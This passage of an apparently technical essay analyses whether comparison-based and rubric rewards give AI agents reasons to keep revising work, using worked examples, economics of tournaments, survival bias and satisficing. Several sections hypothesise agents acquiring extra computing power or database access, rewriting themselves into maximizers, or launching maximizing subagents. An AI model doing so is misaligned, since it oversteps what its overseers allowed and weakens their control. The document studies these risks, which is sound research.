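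In this case the bar determines when a successful search stops, and the price determines whether to search at all. Searching breaks even at a success rate of 2%. Rho and Lee's faster setting is close to this rule, since it stops after the first batch with a draft that appears acceptable, but it uses a budget of 32 drafts instead of Weitzman's price.

A developer rarely knows the success rate for a new prompt, but each failure is evidence that it is low. If she starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after k failures in a row the chance that the next draft succeeds is 1/(k + 2). After 48 failures that chance is down to 2%, and she should give up. This rule only works if her reward model can identify failures. If it rates 5% of unacceptable drafts as acceptable and the policy can't write an acceptable one, there is a 91% chance that it will accept a bad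 memo before the 48th draft.

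## Whether an agent rewarded by comparison would keep working

The three-part claim moves from a reward with no stopping point to an agent with none. That last step needs more premises than the claim states. In best-of-n sampling, a program outside the model decides when to stop, but an agent that writes a single memo has to decide for itself. After each revision, it can submit the memo or go on working. The argument that comparison would make it go on has five premises:

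1. The reward rises with quality at every level of quality.
2. More work raises the quality that a judge is likely to see in the memo.
3. Work costs nothing in reward.
4. Training finds whatever gain remains and reinforces the behaviour that earns it.
5. The habit carries over to longer tasks, where extra time, computing power or access also improves the result.

The argument combines claims that different authors have defended or attacked separately, and none seems to have argued for all five premises together. The premises about the reward and the effort work takes establish only that an agent has an incentive to revise forever. The agent could never learn to do so, or it could learn to do so on memos and behave differently on other tasks.

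### The cost at which revision stops paying

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how many tools, such as search engines and databases, to give an agent before it starts a task. Under its rule, adding another tool is worthwhile only if the expected gain in value per unit of cost is at least the minimum the developer has set. The same rule works for deciding whether to make another revision.

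Suppose each further point of Bradley-Terry score costs the agent c in reward, and the reward is the memo's win rate against a fixed reference. If the memo is s points ahead of the reference, the win rate is σ(s), and it rises by σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) per point. Above the reference, the agent should therefore stop where

σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) = c

| Cost per point | Lead at which the agent stops | Win rate at that lead | Stopping point if the reward is the raw score |
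|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 88.7% | none |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99.0% | none |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 99.9% | none |
| 0 | none | – | none |

An agent rewarded by comparison keeps working at any of these costs if its rivals keep up with it, because extra score then always raises its win rate at the maximum rate, 0.25 per point. An agent rewarded by raw score also keeps working at any of these costs.

Even against a fixed reference, the reward rises with every improvement, because the win rate never quite reaches 100%. When the agent is already ten points ahead, one more point adds 0.00003. A tiny penalty for work would cancel that gain, but without one the agent still has a reason to continue. With a penalty of 0.01 per point, the agent stops 4.6 points ahead of the reference. A client who would have accepted a memo level with the reference then waits for improvements she didn't need, while a client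 who needs 6 points gets too little.

The rule can mislead because it takes only the next step into account. An agent that is 6 points behind the reference gains 0.004 from the next point, less than the 0.01 penalty for the work, so under the rule it should submit at once. Yet continuing until it leads by 4.6 points would add 0.99 to the reward, for a total penalty of 0.11. For a similar reason, Feng and colleagues train their system to compare stopping now with stopping at the best later point. A task may need two tools, and the first is worthless without the second.

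An agent will eventually stop working under any reward if improvements get harder to find fast enough. Suppose the first point carries an effort penalty of 0.01 and the penalty doubles with each further point. An agent that starts level with a fixed reference then stops after three points. If it is instead compared with a rival that keeps up, it stops after five. Even an agent rewarded with the raw score stops after seven.

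The raw score may also stop rising because judges stop caring about further improvement. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) hypothesizes that people are satisfied once an attribute such as harmlessness passes a threshold, which is a score of −12 in its example. If judges are indifferent above the threshold, the fitted scores level off there, and the agent gains nothing by improving further. If they still slightly prefer the more harmless response, the scores keep rising.

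### What contests between workers suggest

Economists have studied the same incentives among employees. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, modelled two workers who compete for a fixed prize, such as a promotion. Each worker's output is μ + ε. The worker controls μ by investing in skill, and ε is luck. Raising μ costs C(μ), and each further unit costs more than the last. The employer pays W₁ to the worker who produces more and W₂ to the other, whatever the margin. If the two workers have the same costs and each responds as well as possible to the other, both stop where

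C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

C′(μ) is the cost of one more unit. g(0) measures how often luck leaves two equal workers nearly tied, which is when a little extra effort decides the winner. If each worker's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of v, then g(0) = 1/(2v√π), which shrinks as luck matters more.

For example, if reaching μ costs μ²/2, the prizes differ by 1 and v is 1, each worker stops at an effort of 0.28. Doubling the difference between the prizes doubles this effort, and doubling v halves it.

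A contest therefore doesn't make people work without limit, even against a rival who matches every improvement. They stop at a point determined by the prize, the noise and the burden of extra effort. The formula doesn't include what the customer needs, so the workers stop at the same point whether their output is useless or far better than anyone requires.

Replacing the rival with a fixed standard doesn't change this. Lazear and Rosen point out that trying to beat a standard has the same incentive effects as trying to beat a person, and that for any standard the employer can find a difference in pay that produces the efficient amount of effort. The standard doesn't have to be the level at which the work becomes acceptable.

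Tournaments are efficient in this model because firms compete for workers. If a firm makes the gap between the prizes too large, its workers overinvest, and another firm can attract them with a smaller gap. The AI case lacks this correction. It also lacks the worker's own cost of effort. If C′ is zero, no level of effort satisfies the equation, so the developer has to supply the cost.

Awkwardly for developers, the equation implies that a more accurate judge gives an agent more reason to keep polishing its work in a close contest. Luck affects the result less, so extra work raises the agent's chance of winning by more.

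Rosen (1985), in *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments*, considered how to keep people working as a knockout contest nears its end. Concentrating the prize money on the top ranks makes the contest look endless to those still in it, as if they always had as many rounds left to win. A policy that trains against its own latest drafts is in a similar position even without a large top prize, because its rivals improve as fast as it does.

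### Work that doesn't improve the memo

More work doesn't always produce a better result. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that kept working after a patch had passed the agents' own tests, and found that one model's later changes broke more patches than they repaired.

An agent can avoid losing ground to a bad revision by keeping the earlier draft, if it can tell which draft is better. Suppose each revision is equally likely to raise or lower the memo's score by one point, and the agent keeps whichever version it thinks is better. If it always judges correctly, it gains an average of half a point per revision. If it is right 57.5% of the time, the accuracy of Writing-Zero's pairwise judge on creative texts, it gains an average of 0.075 points, so gaining one point takes about 13 revisions. If it can only guess, its average gain is zero, however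 many revisions it makes.

Whether the agent keeps working also depends on the judge's taste. If the judge dislikes padding, a memo that keeps growing will eventually lose to its shorter predecessor. But a judge who mistakes length for thoroughness will keep favoring the longer version.

Preferences can also form a cycle. A client might prefer a short memo to a detailed one, a detailed memo to a set of charts, and the charts to the short memo. An agent that keeps revising its memo to beat the previous version could win every comparison and end up back at its first version. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) notes that pairwise preferences are more general than scores because no single scale can represent some preferences, such as cyclic ones. Optimal policies still exist, and they correspond to Nash equilibria, in which neither side can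 do better by changing its behaviour alone. If the client's three preferences are equally strong, the equilibrium is to write each kind of memo a third of the time. No rival beats that policy more than half the time, and an agent that follows it can't raise its win rate against a copy of itself by working more.

### Costs that developers already impose

A developer can combine comparisons with a penalty. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* does this by giving the largest reward to the shortest response that wins. This discourages padding but doesn't penalize time spent working, so an agent could still spend a long time making a memo shorter.

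Context limits make further work riskier towards the end of a run. Suppose a memo would win 90% of its comparisons if submitted now, while an unfinished memo would win none. If one more search carries a 2% risk of running out of context, it has to add more than 1.8 percentage points to the win rate to be worthwhile.

Judges can also weigh effort, but only if they see how the agent produced its answer, as ArenaFlow's judges do. A judge who sees only the memo can't tell whether it took an hour or a week.

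In many systems, the agent's incentives don't determine when it stops. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentLoop* that agents commonly stop at a fixed budget, at a boundary in a predefined workflow, or when the model judges that it has finished. The argument about incentives applies directly only to the last case. With a fixed budget, the program ends the run, though the agent may use the whole budget on a task that needed a tenth of it.

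If a developer discounts later rewards, the agent's stopping point depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. Suppose each step of work adds 0.05 to a memo's raw score, and each step of delay multiplies the final reward by 0.99. Another step increases the reward as long as 0.99(s + 0.05) is greater than the current score s, so the agent stops at a score of about 5. If the developer adds 5 to every score, the agent stops at a memo that would previously have scored about 0. If the scores are negative, delay alone improves the reward. A memo that scores −3 earns a reward of about −1.1 if the agent waits 100 steps before submitting it.

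### When running out of time scores best

Lazear and Rosen found that raising both prizes in a contest equally doesn't change how hard people work, only whether they enter. Similarly, pairwise comparisons leave Bradley-Terry scores free to shift by a constant, which can't change which memo is best but can determine whether the agent submits one.

Suppose every memo the agent can write scores −3, and a run that reaches the time limit without a submission scores 0 because nobody wrote a rule for that case. The agent then scores highest by never submitting. Adding 5 to the score of every memo leaves all comparisons between memos unchanged, but submitting now earns 2, so the agent scores highest by submitting.

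Group-relative training doesn't remove this problem, because the constant is added to the rewards of runs that submit but not to those of runs that time out. If three runs in a group of four submit and the fourth runs out of time, adding the constant changes the fourth run's advantage from 1.73 to −1.73.

When memos vary in quality, the score for a time-out acts as an unintended pass mark. If a time-out scores 0 and the current draft scores −1, the agent has a reason to keep revising until the draft scores above 0 or time runs out. This would make sense if judges accepted a draft scoring 0 half the time, as they do under Rho and Lee's outside option. If the zero is arbitrary, the agent may hold back memos that the client would have accepted.

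Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues encountered this problem in simulated grid worlds in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). In one task, the agent loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal, so it should take the shortest route. If it gains a point for every step instead, it should avoid the goal forever. Judges who compare two equally long stretches of behaviour by their total reward make the same choices in both cases. Reward models fitted to such comparisons performed catastrophically in tasks that could end at different times, until the researchers added a workaround.

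In a follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) compared agents that add up the learned reward over a whole run with agents that use it only to choose the next step. They expected the difference to depend on loops, which are routes that return to their starting point. An agent that adds up reward does best to repeat a loop and never finish if some loop earns a positive total, and does best to finish if every loop loses points. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and 73 of those fitted the prediction. Knox and colleagues warn that an "arbitrary bias to seek or avoid termination" often remains even with the workaround.

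Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, described the same bias in imitation learning, where a second network rewards each step for resembling an expert's. In their example, the expert moves from one position to a second and then to the goal. If rewards are never negative, an agent can go to the second position, step back, approach again and then finish. The step back earns nothing, but the agent earns reward for both approaches. With the example's values, the detour earns about 1.06 and the direct route 0.77. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this survival bias. If every reward is negative, the bias reverses and the agent gains by ending early. In both cases, the period after the task ends implicitly counts as zero reward. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by having the system learn a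 reward for being finished.

This evidence transfers only partly to memos. The agents in these experiments collect reward at every step, whereas a language model agent usually gets one reward, after it submits, and can't raise its total by taking longer. Knox and colleagues (2023) note that standard fine-tuning treats each reply as a separate one-step choice, even in a conversation with many turns. A developer who added up the scores over a whole conversation would reintroduce survival bias, because adding 5 to the score of every reply would then reward the model for keeping the conversation going.

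Early work on learning from comparisons avoided the question. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments because the way an episode ended could give the agent information about the task. In the simulated robotics tasks, for instance, a fall no longer ended the episode but brought a penalty that the agent had to learn. Every episode had the same length, so adding a constant to each step's reward couldn't affect when the agent stopped.

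One way to fix the constant where it matters is to include unfinished runs in the comparisons, as ArenaRL in effect did, so that a missing memo gets a score on the same scale as the finished ones.

Judges could also compare decisions instead of memos. Knox and colleagues argued in 2022 that people often prefer the behaviour that departs least from the best available choice, and proved that such preferences identify the best policies. Their result suggests showing a judge two agents with identical drafts, one of which submits while the other begins another revision, and asking which made the better decision. Her answer depends on whether the draft is good enough, so it contains information about the acceptance bar that comparisons between drafts lack. But she has to know what the client needs and how much another revision would help.

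### Whether training would teach the agent to continue

An incentive matters only if training turns it into behaviour. Language model agents often start by imitating examples of people finishing a task and submitting it, and a KL penalty preserves some of that habit. Under the penalty, training multiplies the odds of choosing one action over another by exp(gain/β), where the gain is the extra reward for the first action and β is the weight of the penalty.

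Suppose the starting model has a finished memo and submits it 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it makes one more revision, which raises the score by a point. The reward is a win rate and β is 0.1.

| Position of the memo | Gain from revising | Chance of revising after training |
|---|---|---|
| Level with a fixed reference | 0.231 | 53% |
| 4 points above a fixed reference | 0.011 | 11% |
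| Any quality, with rivals that have kept up | 0.231 | 53% |

The agent keeps almost all of its habit of submitting when its memo is well ahead of a fixed reference, but it loses the habit at every level of quality when the memo is compared with improving rivals. A larger β would preserve more of the habit in every case.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this trade-off. The gain in average reward from the best possible training equals the strength of the KL penalty times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences between the starting and trained models in both directions. In the earlier example of three equally likely drafts, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a β of 1, training raises the average score from 1 to 1.58, and the two divergences, 0.27 and 0.31, add up to the gain of 0.58. If a developer starts another round of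 training from the resulting policy and measures the penalty from there, the policy can move again.

Training can also reinforce longer runs only if the model sometimes produces them. If the starting model revises a finished memo once in a thousand runs, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain such a run, so an incentive to revise could have no effect for a long time. If the starting model already revises often, because of its examples or instructions, training can reinforce many such runs.

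Even successful training need not produce an agent that wants to win. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that trained agents do not generally optimize reward, at least under methods that adjust the policy directly. On this view, comparisons might teach an agent a routine that ends, such as checking its sources twice and then submitting, even though the reward has no ceiling. Conversely, an agent trained on a reward with a ceiling could pick up the habit of checking until its budget runs out.

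### From more revision to more resources

The last premise is that agents can obtain more time, computing power or access than they were given. Once they can, a bounded task such as a two-page memo would begin to reward acquiring resources.

Suppose the memo scores the same as the reference when the agent uses one unit of computing power, and each doubling of computing power adds one point to the memo's score. The table shows how many units the agent should use for each reward and cost per unit. A rival that matches the agent faces the same cost.

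| Reward | Cost of 0.001 per unit | Cost of 0.0001 per unit | No cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against a fixed reference | 19 | 50 | no limit |
| Win rate against a rival that keeps up | 361 | 3,607 | no limit |
| Raw score | 1,443 | 14,427 | no limit |

When computing power becomes ten times cheaper, the agent with a fixed reference uses less than three times as much of it to write the same two-page memo, while the other two agents use ten times as much. If using a resource carries no penalty, none of the rewards gives the agent a reason to stop acquiring it while the memo keeps improving. Developers may penalize the use of some resources and forget others. An agent penalized for every word it writes, but not for using another database, has an incentive to seek access to that database.

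These figures describe what would be rewarded, but the premise is a prediction about what an agent would do. An agent trained on short memos with a fixed budget may have learned to revise three times and submit, or to do whatever makes winning more likely. The two policies could behave identically in training, but only the second would give the agent a reason to request a larger budget if it could. Training never offered that option, so the comparisons used in it can't show which policy the agent learned.

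The agent could also acquire resources for their own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who eats vegetables to be healthy and may dislike the taste. An assistant that thinks she enjoys vegetables will serve her badly. The paper is about learning people's goals, but the distinction between means and ends applies to trained agents too. An agent that gathers computing power only to improve the memo has no use for more once the memo stops improving, but a ceiling on the memo's reward won't necessarily restrain an agent trained into gathering computing power as an end.

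An experiment could separate these possibilities by training otherwise identical agents, with the same budget, on a win rate against a fixed reference, a win rate against each other or a simple pass mark. Each agent would then be offered more computing power after a client had accepted its memo. If the premise is right, the agents trained against each other would take it most often. If the agents trained on a pass mark took it just as often, comparison would not be the cause.

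## What rubrics and pass marks change

A client can write down what she needs instead of comparing drafts. For the market memo, she might require the right market size, coverage of the main competitors, and a chart. A judge can check a draft against this list without seeing another draft. People call this absolute grading, but the rewards a developer builds from the same list can differ greatly in how much they increase as a draft improves further.

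### Three rewards from one list

Suppose the market size has a weight of 3, the competitors 2 and the chart 1. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-ARROW*, a method for training rubric-based graders, combine a judge's answers with a weighted average:

score = (w₁a₁ + … + w_K a_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and a_k is 1 if the draft meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A memo with the right market size and the competitors but no chart scores 5/6, or 0.83. The developer can use this score as the reward, give a reward of 1 to any memo that scores at least 0.8, or give a reward of 1 only to a memo that meets every criterion.

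| What the memo gets right | Weighted sum | Pass mark of 0.8 | All-or-nothing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market size | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Market size and chart | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Market size and competitors | 0.83 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a memo lacks only the chart, adding it raises the weighted sum by 0.17, leaves the pass-mark reward unchanged, and raises the all-or-nothing reward from 0 to 1. The weighted sum reaches its maximum when the memo meets every item on the list, but it has no threshold for work that is good enough. It gives half the maximum reward to a memo that the client may have no use for, and it still rewards adding the chart when she would have accepted the memo without one.

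A rubric can distinguish the two clients who have the same tastes but different standards, and so can the option to reject every draft. The client who wants a rough picture lists only the market size, while the one writing to investors lists all three criteria. But a pass mark on the total score lets one criterion make up for another. If the developer lowered the mark to 0.6, a memo with a chart but no competitors would pass. A client who needs the competitors included needs a separate check for them.

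The ceiling also depends on the criteria having yes-or-no answers. Our rubric can produce only seven scores, so many drafts will tie. Jiang and colleagues consider ties a fault because they weaken the training signal. They had one AI model write rubrics and another apply them to pick the better answer. Across ten tests, average accuracy was 71.3% when the second model saw the answers side by side and 42.1% when it scored them separately. Tied scores presumably counted as errors.

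Their remedy replaces the yes or no with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". If the judge assigns a 90% probability that a memo covers the competitors, the memo scores 0.8 on that criterion; at 99%, it scores 0.98. This separates the drafts, but it also rewards the agent for continuing to improve its treatment of competitors after the criterion has been met.

The level of a score between 0 and 1 can also be arbitrary. After a warm-up on criterion labels from another model, Jiang and colleagues train their grader on pairwise preferences alone. The part that writes the rubrics earns reward when its rubrics score the preferred answer higher. Apart from a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics, strict and lenient rubrics earn the same reward if they rank the answers the same way, so the preferences don't determine whether a score of 0.83 is good enough.

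### Rubrics that compare

A developer can also use a rubric to compare two answers. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) have an AI judge list the differences between two answers and write weighted criteria for that pair. On each criterion, the judge scores the first answer from −2 (much worse than the second) to 2 (much better). The reward is the weighted average of these scores. During training, the judge compares each answer with another from the same group.

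Suppose memo A and memo B are equal on market size, A is slightly better on competitors, and A has a much better chart. With the same weights as before, A's score is (3×0 + 2×1 + 1×2)/6, or 0.67. Like any tie, the 0 for market size doesn't show whether both memos have it right. If both are wrong, the judge may not write a criterion for it, because the error isn't a difference between them. The system does have separate pass-or-fail checks for things like word limits and unit tests, which a developer can use as hard requirements.

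*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why labels for single criteria contain more information than a preference. If a judge has marked both memos against the rubric, adding up the marks shows which memo scores higher. But the marks can't be worked out from a preference for A, because it combines all the criteria into one verdict.

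We can't tell from a preference for memo A whether either memo passes under our three-criterion rubric. Each criterion can be met or missed, so each memo has eight possible results, which makes 64 combinations for two memos. A has the higher score in 27 of them. With a pass mark of 0.8, both memos pass in one of those 27, only A passes in 12, and neither passes in 14.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues wanted to test judges on single criteria, but their starting dataset, OpenRubrics, had only pairwise labels. So they generated four new answers to each of 1,042 questions and had GPT-4o decide whether each answer met each of six criteria, which came to 25,008 decisions. People who checked 100 answers agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and on 96% of 50 comparisons between answers. Most disagreements were about soft qualities such as completeness and clarity.

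Judges make mistakes under any reward, but an all-or-nothing check compounds them. If a judge is right about each criterion 91% of the time and its errors are independent, a memo that meets all three criteria passes only 75% of the time. With six criteria, it passes 57% of the time. These errors give the agent a reason to keep polishing a memo that already meets the client's requirements.

Rubric sums can nevertheless train a model well. The same researchers built a judge from a 1.7-billion-parameter model by fitting a simple classifier to its internal states, then used the judge's scores to train a policy on science questions. The policy's average rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With an ordinary judge almost five times as large, the policy reached 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long. At 0.643 most answers still had criteria left to meet, so the experiment doesn't show what happens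 once a policy meets them all.

### QUEST's reward for research reports

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried three rewards for reports while developing *QUEST*, a family of open models for web research. They graded reports on four broad criteria: following instructions, comprehensiveness, readability and insight. An AI model broke each one into narrower criteria suited to the question and weighted them.

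At first, a judge read each report on its own and marked every criterion as not satisfied (0), partly satisfied (0.5) or satisfied (1). The total was near 1 in about half of cases, which made good reports hard to tell from poor ones. The team then had a stronger teacher model write a report for each question, and scored the policy's report 0 if it lost to the teacher's, 0.5 if it tied and 1 if it won. The policy was still weak and lost almost every time, so nearly all the scores were 0 and provided little training signal.

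Xie, Lin and colleagues suspect that a judge is too generous when it has nothing to compare a report with. That is plausible, but the two results are also compatible, because a report can meet every criterion on a list and still lose to a better one. Experts in GDPval, similarly, often found losing work acceptable. To find out whether the judge was too generous or the reports were good enough, someone would have had to ask users whether they would accept the reports that scored near 1.

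In the final design, the judge reads the policy's report and a reference report together but scores each one from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The weighted totals, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are J(candidate) and J(reference), and the raw score is

J(candidate) / (J(candidate) + J(reference))

The raw score is 0.5 if the reports are equally good. Unlike the win-or-lose reward, it separates a narrow loss from a heavy one. The team then converts it into five reward levels. The table shows the score a report needs for each level if the reference scores 0.80.

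| Candidate's score | Raw score | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more | 0.5 or more | 1 |
| 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.475 to 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.65 to 0.72 | 0.45 to 0.475 | 0.5 |
| 0.59 to 0.65 | 0.425 to 0.45 | 0.25 |
| below 0.59 | below 0.425 | 0 |

QUEST compares each report with a reference and gives the full rubric reward to any report that matches it, so a far better report gets no more. The win-rate curve, by contrast, is steepest at the reference's level.

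The ceiling isn't perfectly sharp, because judges are inconsistent. If the judge's raw scores vary by about 0.01 from one reading to the next, a report exactly as good as the reference gets the full reward about half the time and 0.75 otherwise. A report with a true raw score of 0.52 would get the full reward about 98% of the time. The agent therefore gains from a small safety margin, but improving the report beyond that adds almost nothing to its reward.

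Citations supply a second incentive. A fact-checking model works out the share of a report's citations that support the claims attached to them, leaving out those it can't decide. The total reward is

0.75 × rubric reward + 0.25 × share supported × rubric reward

A report that matches the reference earns 0.95 if 80% of its citations hold up and 1 if all of them do. The citation part of the reward also has a ceiling, but QUEST's training algorithm divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so small differences can count as much as large ones. If four reports match the reference and 100%, 98%, 96% and 94% of their citations hold up, respectively, they get the same advantages as four drafts in a tournament. The model is therefore still trained to improve citations after its reports are good enough.

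An AI model, by default Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference. Nobody checked whether a user would have accepted it or been content with less, so it doesn't represent a client's standard. Reinforcement learning improved the reports substantially, but QUEST doesn't isolate the effect of the reward's design, because the team abandoned the other two rewards at a preliminary stage, before fully training models with them.

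The team also tried Direct Preference Optimization on pairs of reports ranked by rubric score, but saw no improvement. They suggest that small differences in rubric score may not reflect real differences in quality. If so, a reward can leave out small differences above the reference without losing much information about quality.

### Ranking only the failures

Software offers a clearer bar, because a program can run tests on a patch. But when every attempt at a task fails, a pass-or-fail reward doesn't show which one came closest. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, combine the tests with comparisons:

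reward = 1 if the tests pass, 0 if they fail, plus a bonus or penalty from ranking

The model being trained also acts as the judge. It sees summaries of two attempts at the same task, along with a correct patch, and picks the better attempt. It compares failures only with failures and passes only with passes. The comparisons produce Bradley-Terry scores, which the method converts into small reward adjustments. Attempts close to the group's average get no adjustment. The largest adjustment for a failure and the largest for a pass must add up to less than 1, so the worst pass always earns more than the best failure.

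In the main version, a failure earns between −0.15 and 0.15 and every pass earns exactly 1. Suppose four attempts fail and earn 0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15. If the algorithm subtracts the average reward of the other three attempts from each, the best failure has an advantage of 0.20, so training encourages it. If one attempt passes and the other three earn 0.15, 0 and −0.15, the pass has an advantage of 1 and the best failure has −0.13, so training discourages that failure. Comparisons between failures therefore guide the agent towards a working patch, and once an attempt passes, the test results mostly determine which attempts training encourages.

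The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

| Attempts the judge ranked | Average solved per try | Solved in at least one of three tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| Passes | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Passes and failures | 33.1% | 44.6% |
| Failures | 33.2% | 46.6% |

Random adjustments of the same size gave 30.9%, so the ranking itself seems to matter. Ranking the failures raised the average from 32.1% to 34.7% with longer training, and from 34.4% to 35.5% with a 32-billion-parameter model. These gains are modest, and repeated tests of the same model varied by a point or more in some settings.

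Ranking passes as well as failures brought no measurable benefit. This is some evidence that a developer can stop using comparisons once work reaches the pass mark without losing much. But these agents solved only about a third of the test problems, so improving their failures was bound to matter more than refining their successes. The result might differ for an agent that nearly always passes.

The judge preferred efficient attempts with targeted fixes and no unnecessary changes, provided the agent had verified the result, so a better pass wasn't necessarily a longer one. Ranking passes by that standard could even teach an agent to do less, but it wouldn't teach the agent to stop at a level the client has chosen.

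### Thresholds on some qualities and not others

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* applies thresholds while a model is writing, without further training. Its method, SITAlign, draws on satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people often look for an option that is good enough. It maximizes one quality, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, to reach a set level.

At each step, SITAlign considers ten possible next pieces of text and estimates how helpful and harmless the finished answer would be after each. It gives harmlessness only as much weight as is needed to reach the threshold. If the answer would be well above the threshold anyway, harmlessness gets no weight, and the choice depends on helpfulness and the usual penalty for departing from the starting model. A fixed weighted sum would keep giving up helpfulness for more harmlessness even above the threshold.

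*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* compares SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted mix, with GPT-4 as the judge. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3% higher with a threshold on harmlessness, and about 10% higher with a threshold on humour instead. The weighted mix did better on the qualities that had thresholds, as one would expect. Raising the harmlessness threshold made answers less helpful, and beyond some point it hardly made them more harmless.

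The threshold of −12, on a scale from −36 to 0, came from a test in which GPT-4 judged over 90% of answers above that score to be harmless. Some answers above the threshold are therefore harmful. The requirement applies to the expected score, so an individual answer can fall below the threshold.

SITAlign always rewards more helpfulness, so it doesn't give the agent a reason to stop. To get a memo that is good enough and finished promptly, the developer would instead have to set a threshold for quality and minimize the time spent. The agent would then do the least work that gives, say, a 95% chance that the client accepts the memo.

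### When the agent isn't sure it has passed

An agent usually submits a memo without knowing whether the client will accept it. Suppose acceptance earns a reward of 1, rejection earns 0, and the memo has a 95% chance of acceptance. The agent can raise this to 99% by checking its figures and correcting any errors. Another check would raise it to 99.9%.

The first check adds 0.04 to the expected reward, and the second adds 0.009. If checking carries no penalty, both are worthwhile, and so is any further check that might find an error. So even with a hard pass mark, the expected reward keeps rising by smaller and smaller amounts, much like the win rate against a fixed reference. The agent checks once before submitting if the penalty per check is 0.01, and twice if it is 0.001.

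A pass mark limits the incentive to do more work but doesn't remove it. Once an agent has a 95% chance of passing, all further checking combined can add at most 0.05 to its expected reward. A small penalty for using resources outweighs most of that gain, provided that the developer's penalty covers every resource the agent can use.

Checking raises an agent's expected reward only if the agent can act on the result. Rereading a memo it can't change may make the agent more certain about its chances of acceptance, but doesn't improve them. An agent that values certainty for its own sake might keep checking anyway, but a reward for acceptance gives it no reason to.

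Setting the target on the chance of success instead could avoid the problem. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a LessWrong post, Armstrong (2011) defines a satisficer as an agent that is content once its expected utility, the average value of the outcomes it foresees, reaches a certain level. In his example, each paperclip has a utility of 1 and the target is 9, so the agent is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips (0.9 × 10 = 9). By contrast, an agent that maximizes a capped utility might "obsessively count" the paperclips it already has. In the memo example, a satisficer with a target of 0.95 would submit the memo once it is 95% sure of success and skip the checks.

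### Whether a satisficer would stay one

Armstrong then argues that such an agent may not remain content with enough:

1. A maximizer always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. A satisficer sometimes chooses a different one.
2. Expected utility is therefore at least as high if a maximizer is pursuing the goal as if a satisficer is.
3. A satisficer with a plan for reaching its target could instead turn itself into a maximizer, which would carry out that plan or a better one.
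4. If the plan is complicated and the agent can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer is the easier way to reach the target.

A reader's example, which Armstrong added to the post, shows that a satisficer may even have to rewrite itself as a maximizer to reach its target. Sally needs an expected 9 paperclips and is about to enter a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, he offers her 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she becomes a maximizer before the toss, she will hold out for 10, which raises her expectation to the 9 she needs.

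Sally's problem comes from deciding one step at a time. If she could commit to a complete strategy before the toss, she would plan to refuse the 9 and wouldn't need to rewrite herself. Armstrong accepts this but thinks it supports his argument, since such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer. Another reader replies that the resemblance is only partial, because a satisficer can still use some other rule to choose among several strategies that reach the target.

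On Armstrong's definition, a satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason either to become a maximizer or to avoid becoming one. One reader gives the example of a choice between 20 paperclips for certain and a 90% chance of an astronomical number. Both are enough for a target of 9, so the definition allows either. A rule that favours the option with the least work would make the agent safer, but the designer has to add it.

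A different objection is that the designer should write the utility function so that the agent is satisfied with enough. If utility rises with the expected number of paperclips up to 9 and then stays flat, the agent doesn't care whether it becomes a maximizer. If utility is 1 when the agent expects between 8 and 11 paperclips and 0 otherwise, it has a reason to remain as it is, since a paperclip maximizer would overshoot. Armstrong replies that both agents are maximizers with a bounded utility. He and the objector agree about how each agent would behave and disagree mainly about what to call them.

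Other readers point out that a satisficer could build a maximizer to do the work instead of changing itself, and that the maximizer might keep going after its builder was satisfied. This is the easiest version to imagine with present systems. An agent that needs a passable memo could tell another agent to make it as good as possible, because that instruction is shorter than describing what would be good enough.

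Armstrong's argument concerns agents that calculate expected utility and can choose what kind of agent to be. If training on a pass mark instead produces an agent that follows a routine, neither the argument nor the replies to it help much in predicting when that agent will stop.

### Aiming at a target instead of a minimum

SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximize, replaces the satisficer's minimum with a target. Its agents try to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a chosen value, called the aspiration. The project notes that an agent with only a minimum to meet would "still be happy to maximize". Maximizing would make SatisfIA's agents miss their target, unless the target is the highest value they can reach.

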